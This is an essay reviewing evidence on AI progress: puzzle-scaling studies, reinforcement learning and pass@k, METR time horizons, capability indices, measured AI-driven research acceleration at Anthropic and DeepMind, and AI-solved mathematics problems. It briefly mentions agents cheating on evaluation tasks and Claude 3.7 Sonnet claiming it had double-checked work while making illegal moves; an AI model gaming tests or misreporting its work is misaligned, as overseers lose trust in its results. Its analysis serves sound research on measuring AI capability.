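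Models' resistance to rewording seems to depend largely on their ability. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that different alterations act much like interchangeable noise, and that models resist them better on tasks they do well. The connection is looser for agents, which carry out multistep work with software tools. *AgentPerturb* (October 2026) tested ten frontier models on 25 tasks from each of its benchmarks, first in the normal form and then with 12 kinds of alteration. Some models that scored the same on the normal tasks lost very different amounts on the altered ones. Kimi K3 ranked first for robustness on APEX-Agents but only near the middle on Toolathlon. With 25 tasks per benchmark, chance could explain some of that difference.

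### Puzzles that get longer

To test greater difficulty, researchers need problems that can be made larger without changing their rules. Shojaee and colleagues used four such puzzles. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The same simple procedure works for any number of disks, but the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

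Shojaee and co-authors ran each model 25 times on each size of puzzle. Every reasoning model they tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did well on small puzzles, but its accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones, at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models also began to write out less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution procedure did not help. The researchers suggested that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

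Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. In another of the puzzles, River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. With a boat that holds three, no solution exists for six or more pairs, so the models had failed at an impossible task. In the Tower of Hanoi, some models stopped early and wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one. He ran only a few trials, and the models could have remembered the program, which is a standard textbook exercise.

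The Apple researchers dropped the impossible puzzles and the largest towers but kept their conclusion. They pointed out that with eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255, long before a model could run out of space. The models also failed River Crossing with as few as three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) found that each side was partly right. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so the length of the answer was not a problem, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Longer puzzles were not always harder for it, though. It reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

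Performance can also collapse suddenly without any breakdown in reasoning, for example if a model has a fixed chance of getting each move right and one mistake ruins the solution.

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% |

A model with a constant 1% chance of error on each move would seem to lose its ability to reason as the puzzle grew from five disks to eight. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks' labels shuffled so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, in the way we would expect if small random errors were accumulating.

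Apple's data don't entirely fit the simplest version of this account. Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10, so its error rate probably depended on the size of the puzzle. The researchers found that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words. That rules out one source of small errors, but a model can make mistakes without any randomness.

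If small errors are the main cause, better models should fail at harder levels, and they do. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on puzzles with numbered levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. Only Gemini solved the fourth level of a water-jug puzzle, and no model solved the fifth. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 are about a year older than the leading models of December 2026.

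These tests also banned tools. Apple's team compared this to a mathematics exam where students must integrate by hand because the teacher wants to see whether they understand. That makes sense for studying how a model reasons. For general AI, I think the result with tools matters more, since a model that can write and run code can do so for any puzzle. Few people would attempt 1,023 moves in their heads either.

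### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Much of the progress in reasoning models comes from reinforcement learning. This training might teach a model to solve problems it previously couldn't, or it might only make the model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. In the second case, pretraining sets a limit and the gains should eventually run out.

Researchers try to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try, the chance that 100 independent tries all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The model therefore has about an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once, even though it nearly always fails on a single try.

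Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with versions that had also undergone reinforcement learning, across several model families, sizes and training methods. The versions with reinforcement learning did better when given one try at each problem. Given enough tries, the base models caught up and solved some problems that the other versions did not. Yue and colleagues concluded that all the reasoning methods used by the models with reinforcement learning were already present in the base models.

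Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems on any one try. Training raises this to 90% on eight of them and lowers it to zero on the other two, perhaps because the model has stopped trying an unusual approach that those two need. The average score on one try rises from 2% to 72%, but the expected share of problems solved at least once in 100 tries falls from 87% to 80%. The trained model is much more useful, but it can solve only eight of the problems, while the base model can solve all ten given enough tries.

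One reason to be careful with this evidence is that a model can get an answer right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Programming problems are less prone to this problem because a random guess almost never passes the tests.

The other is that greater reliability on short steps can amount to a new ability on long tasks. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each right 2% of the time, its chance of finishing is about 1 in 10¹⁷. At 90% per step, the chance is 35%. Nobody could ever have seen the base model's ability to do the task, even if we say it already had it. The distinction also matters less when a computer can check the answers, because a user can run a model 100 times and keep the attempt that works, whereas someone would have to read all 100 versions of an essay or a business plan.

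Longer training produced a different result. In ProRL (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the base model never solved at any number of attempts they tested. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. This suggests that Yue and his co-authors were partly measuring the effect of short training on familiar kinds of problem.

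The Apple study also compared models with and without reasoning, letting both write the same total amount. The two did about equally well on the MATH-500 problems, but the reasoning models were ahead on the 2024 AIME and further ahead on the 2025 AIME. They also led on puzzles of medium difficulty, though neither kind could solve the hardest ones. The older problems may have been easier, or more of them may have been in the training data. Either way, a study that used only MATH-500 would have missed the reasoning models' advantage.

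By June 2026, researchers were trying to push past the limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a training procedure that first uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of a base model's ability. It then adds guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond that edge, and uses reinforcement learning to make the new methods reliable. The procedure raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families.

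It seems that reinforcement learning often just makes a model more reliable, but that it can do more. The curriculum result leaves open how much a model can discover without help, because the teacher supplied some of the ideas. We also can't run the comparison on the strongest systems, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the base models behind them.

### Training in one field, testing in another

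Testing whether skills carry over to more distant tasks needs a different kind of experiment, in which researchers train a model in one field and test it in others. Huan and colleagues did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). Among more than 20 open reasoning models, they found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. They then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, using two methods. Training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at other tasks, while the gains from reinforcement learning carried over to other fields fairly well. So whether training generalises depends on the method as well as the subject.

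Evidence from fields without checkable answers is mostly anecdotal. Sotala noticed no clear difference in fiction when he turned on Claude's reasoning. A commenter replied that DeepSeek-R1, whose training relied heavily on checkable problems, led a creative writing benchmark at the time, although another AI model did the judging. Someone else found R1 very hard to steer when co-writing a story. Gains may not appear even in a field with clear rules. In one commenter's chess games, o3 and o4-mini did worse than GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training, and o4-mini allowed checkmate within six moves. One game per model is too few to support a conclusion, but the results are a reason to run a proper test.

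Patel took AI companies' spending as evidence that their models generalise weakly. In December 2025, he pointed out that the companies were paying for specially built practice environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building a financial model in a spreadsheet. People don't have to rehearse every piece of software before they start a job. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn at work as people do, and that general AI is not close if they won't.

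Amodei replied to him in February 2026 that GPT-1, which was trained on a narrow collection of text, generalised poorly, while GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the web, began to generalise well. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same path as its training tasks broaden from competition mathematics to programming and then to many others. If so, a company buys a spreadsheet environment partly to teach a model to use spreadsheets and partly to make its training more varied, which may produce a more general skill.

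Patel's comparison also somewhat overstates how well people generalise. A commenter on Sotala's essay noted that when psychologists teach students a puzzle and then change its names and appearance, the students often fail to apply what they learned. Separately, a company might buy the training even if its models could learn on the job, because teaching a common tool once is cheaper than having millions of copies each learn it.

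The spending alone can't settle this, but the amount of practice each new skill needs could. Suppose a company needs 1,000 practice tasks to teach its model a first piece of office software. If the fiftieth piece still needs 1,000, Patel is right, and the company is collecting skills one by one. If it needs only 20, training on varied software has produced a more general ability. The fiftieth piece should be unlike the other 49, since help that works on one task can be useless on a similar one, as the Duke harness was on one of two ARC-AGI-3 games. Companies could run this test with data they already have.

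### What a list of failures proves

Sotala's April 2025 essay takes a less formal approach. He collected simple things that models got wrong despite succeeding at much harder ones. In one puzzle, six named pieces sit on a three-by-three grid, and the task is to rearrange them in as few moves as possible. The minimum is 15 moves, but GPT-4.5 answered 30. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made illegal moves and lost track of pieces, even though it wrote several times that it had double-checked. Claude also wrote a scene in which a character left her jacket in a closet with an object in the pocket, then later touched the object in her pocket.

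Sotala thought that models tend to fit a problem to a familiar pattern without looking closely at how it differs. He was sure that companies could easily train models not to do this on any particular task, so he wrote that later models passing everything on his list would be "zero evidence" that they could reach AGI.

This can be right only for passes that came after companies had a chance to train on the list. A pass without such training should raise our confidence that a model generalises, if a failure should lower it.

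The first successes came too early to result from such training. In the comments, readers reported that o1, o3 and o4-mini had solved the sliding puzzle. OpenAI had released o1 months before the essay, so it can't have trained o1 on Sotala's version. Readers reported that o1 and o3 wrote a short program to search through the possible moves, and one suspected that o4-mini had done the same. Claude could do this too when Sotala began by asking how one might solve such puzzles in general. It described a suitable method, then wrote the code and found the 15-move answer. So Claude originally failed because it didn't choose a method it already had, much like the base models that know how to solve a problem but rarely do.

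Sotala had been about 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture. After a commenter argued that longer reasoning training might fix such failures, he worked through how a model could learn to check its own work and lowered his confidence to 30% at most. He still expected general AI to need at least a few more breakthroughs.

A list like his is most useful when it first appears, because it shows that high scores elsewhere had not guaranteed these simple abilities. It becomes less useful after that, whereas a private list stays useful for longer. Sotala quotes someone who had written ten logic puzzles about two years earlier to measure progress towards AGI. DeepSeek scored 2 on them and o3-mini scored 3. If the puzzles have stayed private, a score of 10 from a 2026 model would be real evidence, but only about those ten logic puzzles.

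His forecast has held up unevenly. He expected models to keep improving where a computer can generate and check endless examples, but to produce few novel results and to generalise poorly outside those fields. AI systems have since proved mathematical theorems that people had failed to prove, so he was wrong about novelty in mathematics. But mathematics is the field where checking is easiest, and controlled tests have so far provided very little evidence about new fields without checkable answers, the last row of the table.

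## Trend lines: whether progress has sped up, and what that implies

A controlled test shows how one model copes with a changed problem. To find out whether AI progress has sped up, we need to measure weak and strong models from many years on the same scale. Ordinary benchmarks do this poorly because models soon reach the maximum score.

### Time horizons

The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) avoids the ceiling by measuring tasks in human working time, which has no upper limit. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan et al.).

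METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first pays professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can mark them. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.

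METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The curve works with ratios, so going from one hour to two counts for as much as going from ten hours to twenty.

Success rates fall surprisingly slowly as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, which implies a curve with a β of about 0.58. On that curve, the model would succeed at 90% of seven-minute tasks and 43% of eight-hour ones. Making a task about 70 times as long only halves the chance of success, so something besides length must matter a great deal.

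METR's data on GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, also support this. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon therefore averages over tasks a model can do and tasks it can't. If a model lacks some ability altogether, it will always fail the tasks that need that ability, but its horizon can keep growing as it improves on other tasks.

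### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

The last figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. METR changed its tasks over this period, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the first and last alone imply a doubling time of roughly four months.

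The original paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. They now grow 10 times a year, so progress by this measure has clearly sped up. Most of the change seems to date from around 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, already put growth at about 10 times a year, and the horizons of public models have since grown at a roughly constant rate.

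The same post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a low base. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a model's training computing power, multiplying that amount by ten raises the total by only 9%. If it uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

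Some of the earlier speed-up may come from the measuring scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model moving through the easier range would seem to improve faster than it really did. But the models in the table all had time horizons above 30 minutes, where Fithian found that the scale works well, so this effect can't explain the growth since March 2025.

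### How uncertain the horizons are

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. For Opus 4.5, it ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*. The intervals are wide partly because the fitted curve of success rate against task length is flat. With Opus 4.5's slope (β), a task the model completes 60% of the time is half as long as one it completes 50% of the time, so an error of ten percentage points in the success rate can change the horizon by a factor of two.

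The other difficulty was a shortage of hard tasks. If a suite has only ten very long tasks and a model completes five, it could easily have completed three or seven by chance. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged suite had few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update added much longer tasks.

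The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons in several ways. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. METR also ignores failed human attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are, and counting them raised the horizons by 28–47%. Yet the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that affects all the models equally cancels out of the growth rate. The error would not cancel if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, because those tasks would look too short and growth would look too slow. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

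The philosopher Toby Ord worried that companies might be completing longer tasks only by spending far more on each one, in which case the trend would partly measure spending. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this with METR's data by counting only the successes that cost less than a set fraction of a human's pay. Even with the limit at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons doubled about every three months, so rising spending per task evidently wasn't driving the trend in the models Redwood examined.

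### Extrapolating to a month of work

A person working full time puts in about 167 hours a month. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/27), or 2.63, doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 9.5 months, until September 2027. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it would take about 18 months, until the middle of 2028.

The estimate depends more on the required reliability than on the starting point. If 27 hours overstates today's true horizon by a factor of 2.3, the month-long horizon arrives 4.3 months later. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both had 80% horizons about a tenth as long as their 50% horizons. If that gap persisted, a model would reach a month-long horizon at 80% reliability about a year after reaching it at 50%.

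A month-long horizon would be impressive, and it would count against some of the obstacles that theorists have proposed. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks. A month spent debugging a complex system counts as long because each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A system probably couldn't do that without some ability to plan and to keep track of its own work.

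Even a very long time horizon on METR's tasks would not show that AI could do a month of an employee's work. The people METR times start with almost no background, so it compares its tasks with what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do. Much of what an experienced employee does in a month depends on what they learned in earlier months, so a model could have a very long horizon without continual learning.

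METR's tasks also have clear instructions and a program to score them, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. There is a similar gap in real use inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October.

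Other kinds of work may be far behind. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) predicted that horizons across all economically valuable tasks would differ by several orders of magnitude. The slowest progress it reported was in Tesla's self-driving software, at about 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate, a one-minute horizon would take about ten years to reach one hour. But METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, and thought that fields with horizons then of seconds or minutes might reach days or weeks within five years.

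In its November update, METR tried to measure work that requires judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and her co-authors found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. But a model can reach a 27-hour time horizon on checkable tasks and still fail to design a useful evaluation, so the time horizon doesn't measure general AI.

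### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A capability index covers more kinds of task than METR's suite by combining many benchmarks into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from Epoch AI. An index of this type gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α. A computer then chooses all these numbers so that the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

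fits the published results as closely as possible. Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with an ability of 140 should score 50% on it, one with 150 should score 73%, and one with 160 should score 88%. The index can compare an early model with a recent one even if they never took the same test, as long as models in between took some of the tests that each of them did.

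Benchmark scores rise and fall together closely enough that a single number summarizes them reasonably well. But that number can show whether progress has sped up only if each extra point represents the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability meets this condition. Suppose three models released a year apart score 100, 110 and 130. The yearly gain seems to have doubled, from 10 points to 20. But since we can be sure only of the models' order, we could just as well relabel the last score as 120, which keeps the order and removes the acceleration.

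The objection is right in principle, but the index has some connection to other measures. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If the rule keeps holding as scores rise, a steeper index line means that horizons are doubling more often, regardless of what a point measures. Todd used a similar conversion to estimate that the strongest models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

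Even on a good scale, a few strong models in a row can look like acceleration. Suppose an index rose by 15 points a year in the past, and individual models typically land 4 points above or below the trend. Eight new models, evenly spaced over one year, then suggest a rise of 28 points a year. The standard error of that estimate is about 4.3 points a year. The increase of 13 points a year is three times as large, so it is unlikely to be chance. If the same eight models came out within six months, the standard error would be 8.6, too large to rule out chance.

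Analysts also choose where the trend line bends. If they look at the graph first and put the bend where the change seems largest, they will find acceleration too often. The best protection is to repeat the calculation with different starting dates, models and benchmarks.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of a recent speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

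AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two. METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

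Outsiders had missed some of this because the best models were private. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument hard to defend.

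The result is fairly sensitive to the method, with reasonable alternatives giving between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old pace. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason is that the earlier AECI figures understated how good Anthropic's models were, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. Naam adds that Anthropic was catching up with the leading companies for part of the period. A company that starts behind can accelerate without the frontier speeding up, so the 1.4 may be the better guide to AI as a whole.

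METR also did not claim to have measured progress in general. According to the news agency AP, it warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so an obstacle that mainly affects other work could have remained unchanged.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration in October was due to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called this guess substantially uncertain. If we take at face value both that share and the overall speedup to 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI help.

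METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in late 2025. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these could not explain why it lasted. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Anthropic also said that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, calculated that this implies each researcher's effective output more than doubled, if the code was as good and as concise as before.

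Higher productivity does not speed up progress by the same factor, because researchers also need compute for their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With research compute unchanged, multiplying labour by 12 would speed up progress only 3.9 times. That is still about twice what METR measured, so employees probably overestimate their gains, or the remaining improvements are harder to find. To speed up progress 1.9 times through labour alone, AI would have to multiply the researchers' effective labour by 3.2.

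Tadepalli mainly argues that research compute also increased. METR had ruled out the compute used to train models, but companies also use a lot of compute to test ideas, and they have good reason to buy more when their researchers produce more ideas. His estimate lowers AI's share of the speed-up to below 50%. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, also find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. But if Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still an indirect cause. The role of compute matters for predicting future progress because a speed-up that depends on ever larger purchases could end if money or chips run out.

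We can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up research but says it is hard to tell by how much. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The 80% is best treated as the opinion of well-informed outsiders, whereas the 1.9 comes with a published method and an interval.

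METR also disagreed with Anthropic about timing. Anthropic's August risk report said its models had not reached a threshold the company had set for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that July's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

### A steady line at Google DeepMind

By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The new Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the lab attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

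A few weeks later, the lab's message had changed. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior leaders, said in an interview published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

These statements conflict less than they seem to. If improvements became twice as hard to find over a year, and AI made researchers twice as effective, the index would rise at its old rate despite AI's large contribution. The lab's situation may also have changed between October and late November. But an executive's remark about the causes of success is weaker evidence than a measured index. Nobody outside either company has compared the two labs using the same index and method. A speed-up at one leading lab and a steady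 pace at another would fit METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers fairly well.

### Will faster research remove the remaining obstacles?

Some people think acceleration makes it almost unnecessary to identify the abilities AI still lacks. If AI speeds up AI research, better models arrive sooner, and they speed up research further. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. An obstacle that would have taken ten years to remove at the old pace would take five years at twice the pace and one year at ten times the pace.

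How quickly research accelerates depends on how much progress it takes to double its speed again. Suppose research now runs at twice its old speed, and each further doubling requires the amount of progress that used to take two years. The next doubling would take one year, the one after it six months, then three months, and progress would become unlimited within two years. If each doubling instead required twice as much progress as the last, every doubling would take a year, which is very fast but not explosive. If each required four times as much as the last, the doublings would take one year, then two, then four. Anthropic has had about one doubling, which is compatible with all three scenarios.

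METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, data or compute that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months. It said it was not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

The main reply is that faster work on known methods need not produce the missing ideas. AI can write code, run experiments and tune a training process, all of which improve an existing approach but may not help much if the approach itself is wrong. Suppose overcoming an obstacle takes two years of waiting for the right idea and six years of engineering to make it work. If AI makes the engineering six times as fast but doesn't speed up the idea, the total falls from eight years to three, and even faster engineering can't bring it below two.

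This reply is weaker than it looks, because engineering and ideas are hard to separate. Researchers often find ideas by trying things, and a lab that can run six times as many experiments will find more of them. AI systems have also started to supply ideas, at least in mathematics. Faster engineering should therefore bring new ideas sooner too, though the speedup may be much less than sixfold.

The sceptics' best evidence is METR's test in which no AI-designed evaluation was useful. Designing an evaluation is a small piece of real AI research, and it is hard because nobody can easily check whether a new test measures anything important. It is similarly hard to check which ideas for continual learning are worth pursuing. If models improve quickly at this kind of work, the argument from faster research becomes much stronger. If they keep improving mainly on tasks that a program can score, we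 should expect research to speed up sooner on obstacles with a clear test, such as learning one fact without forgetting another, than on obstacles that nobody yet knows how to measure.

### Comparing AI and people by what they spend

Time horizons are hard to apply to research because research tasks often have no clear end. Someone can always make a program a little faster or a model's predictions a little better. For such tasks, METR proposes the expenditure horizon, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

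The idea comes from METR's earlier tests, in which AI agents often made quick progress on simple, low-budget tasks but fell behind as the tasks became harder and the budgets grew. In the invented example below, the aim is to make a program run faster.

| Budget | Gain by a person | Gain by an AI |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2% | 12% |
| $1,000 | 12% | 25% |
| $5,000 | 30% | 30% |
| $20,000 | 50% | 31% |

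The expenditure horizon is $5,000. A test that gave both sides $1,000 would show the AI far ahead, and one that gave both $20,000 would show it far behind, so the result of an ordinary comparison depends on the chosen budget. METR (2026) discusses the alternatives in a July note. Reporting a model's highest score on a generous budget doesn't work if the score never levels off, and reporting what the model spends to reach a fixed score doesn't work if it can't reach that score.

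How the AI's results change as spending rises is also relevant to whether ideas are missing. In the example, the AI gains almost nothing from its last $15,000, as we might expect of a system that has run through the methods it knows, while the person keeps finding new methods.

An expenditure horizon can grow just because AI becomes cheaper, but only up to a point. If AI became almost free but no more capable, the horizon would stop at what a person has to spend to match the AI's 31%, a little over $5,000. To push the horizon to $20,000, the AI would have to find the improvements it currently misses.

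## Open problems solved in mathematics and science

The most direct way to test whether AI can find methods that people have missed is to give it unsolved problems. A model can't have memorised the answer to such a problem, because no answer existed, so a correct solution is strong evidence that it did more than recall leaked answers. Experts have also tried these problems and failed, which provides a human comparison.

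Some open problems have defeated generations of mathematicians, while others are open only because nobody has spent a week on them or noticed the solution in an old paper. A challenge called First Proof tried to control for this in February 2026. Mathematicians picked ten research questions unlikely to have appeared in training data and gave entrants a week, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). AI models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

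### What AI solved in 2026

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes in one complex number (a number with a real and an imaginary part) and gives out another. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that this function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is 1/2. The positions of these zeros govern how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

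The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. A Lean proof can be valid and still prove the wrong statement, so the checkers also had to confirm that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they finished both jobs in a day. Alpöge says that he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

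Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. It sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some results without them could contain errors and promised to publish corrections as new versions, Free Press Journal also reports.

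The number of problems attempted matters as much as the number solved. In August, OpenAI announced ten solutions that cost less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Ten solutions could come from a model that solves half of what it tries or from one that solves one problem in a thousand. The October release gave both numbers, 372 solved out of 4,000 attempted, and 9% is a remarkable rate for problems that experts had left unsolved.

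The model solved 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, according to Zvi in *AI #189*. Even if OpenAI posed all 500, the model solved 18% of them, compared with about 8% of the other 3,500. The model may have done better on famous problems because people have written more about them, or OpenAI may have left out solutions to minor problems, which would make the 8% figure too low.

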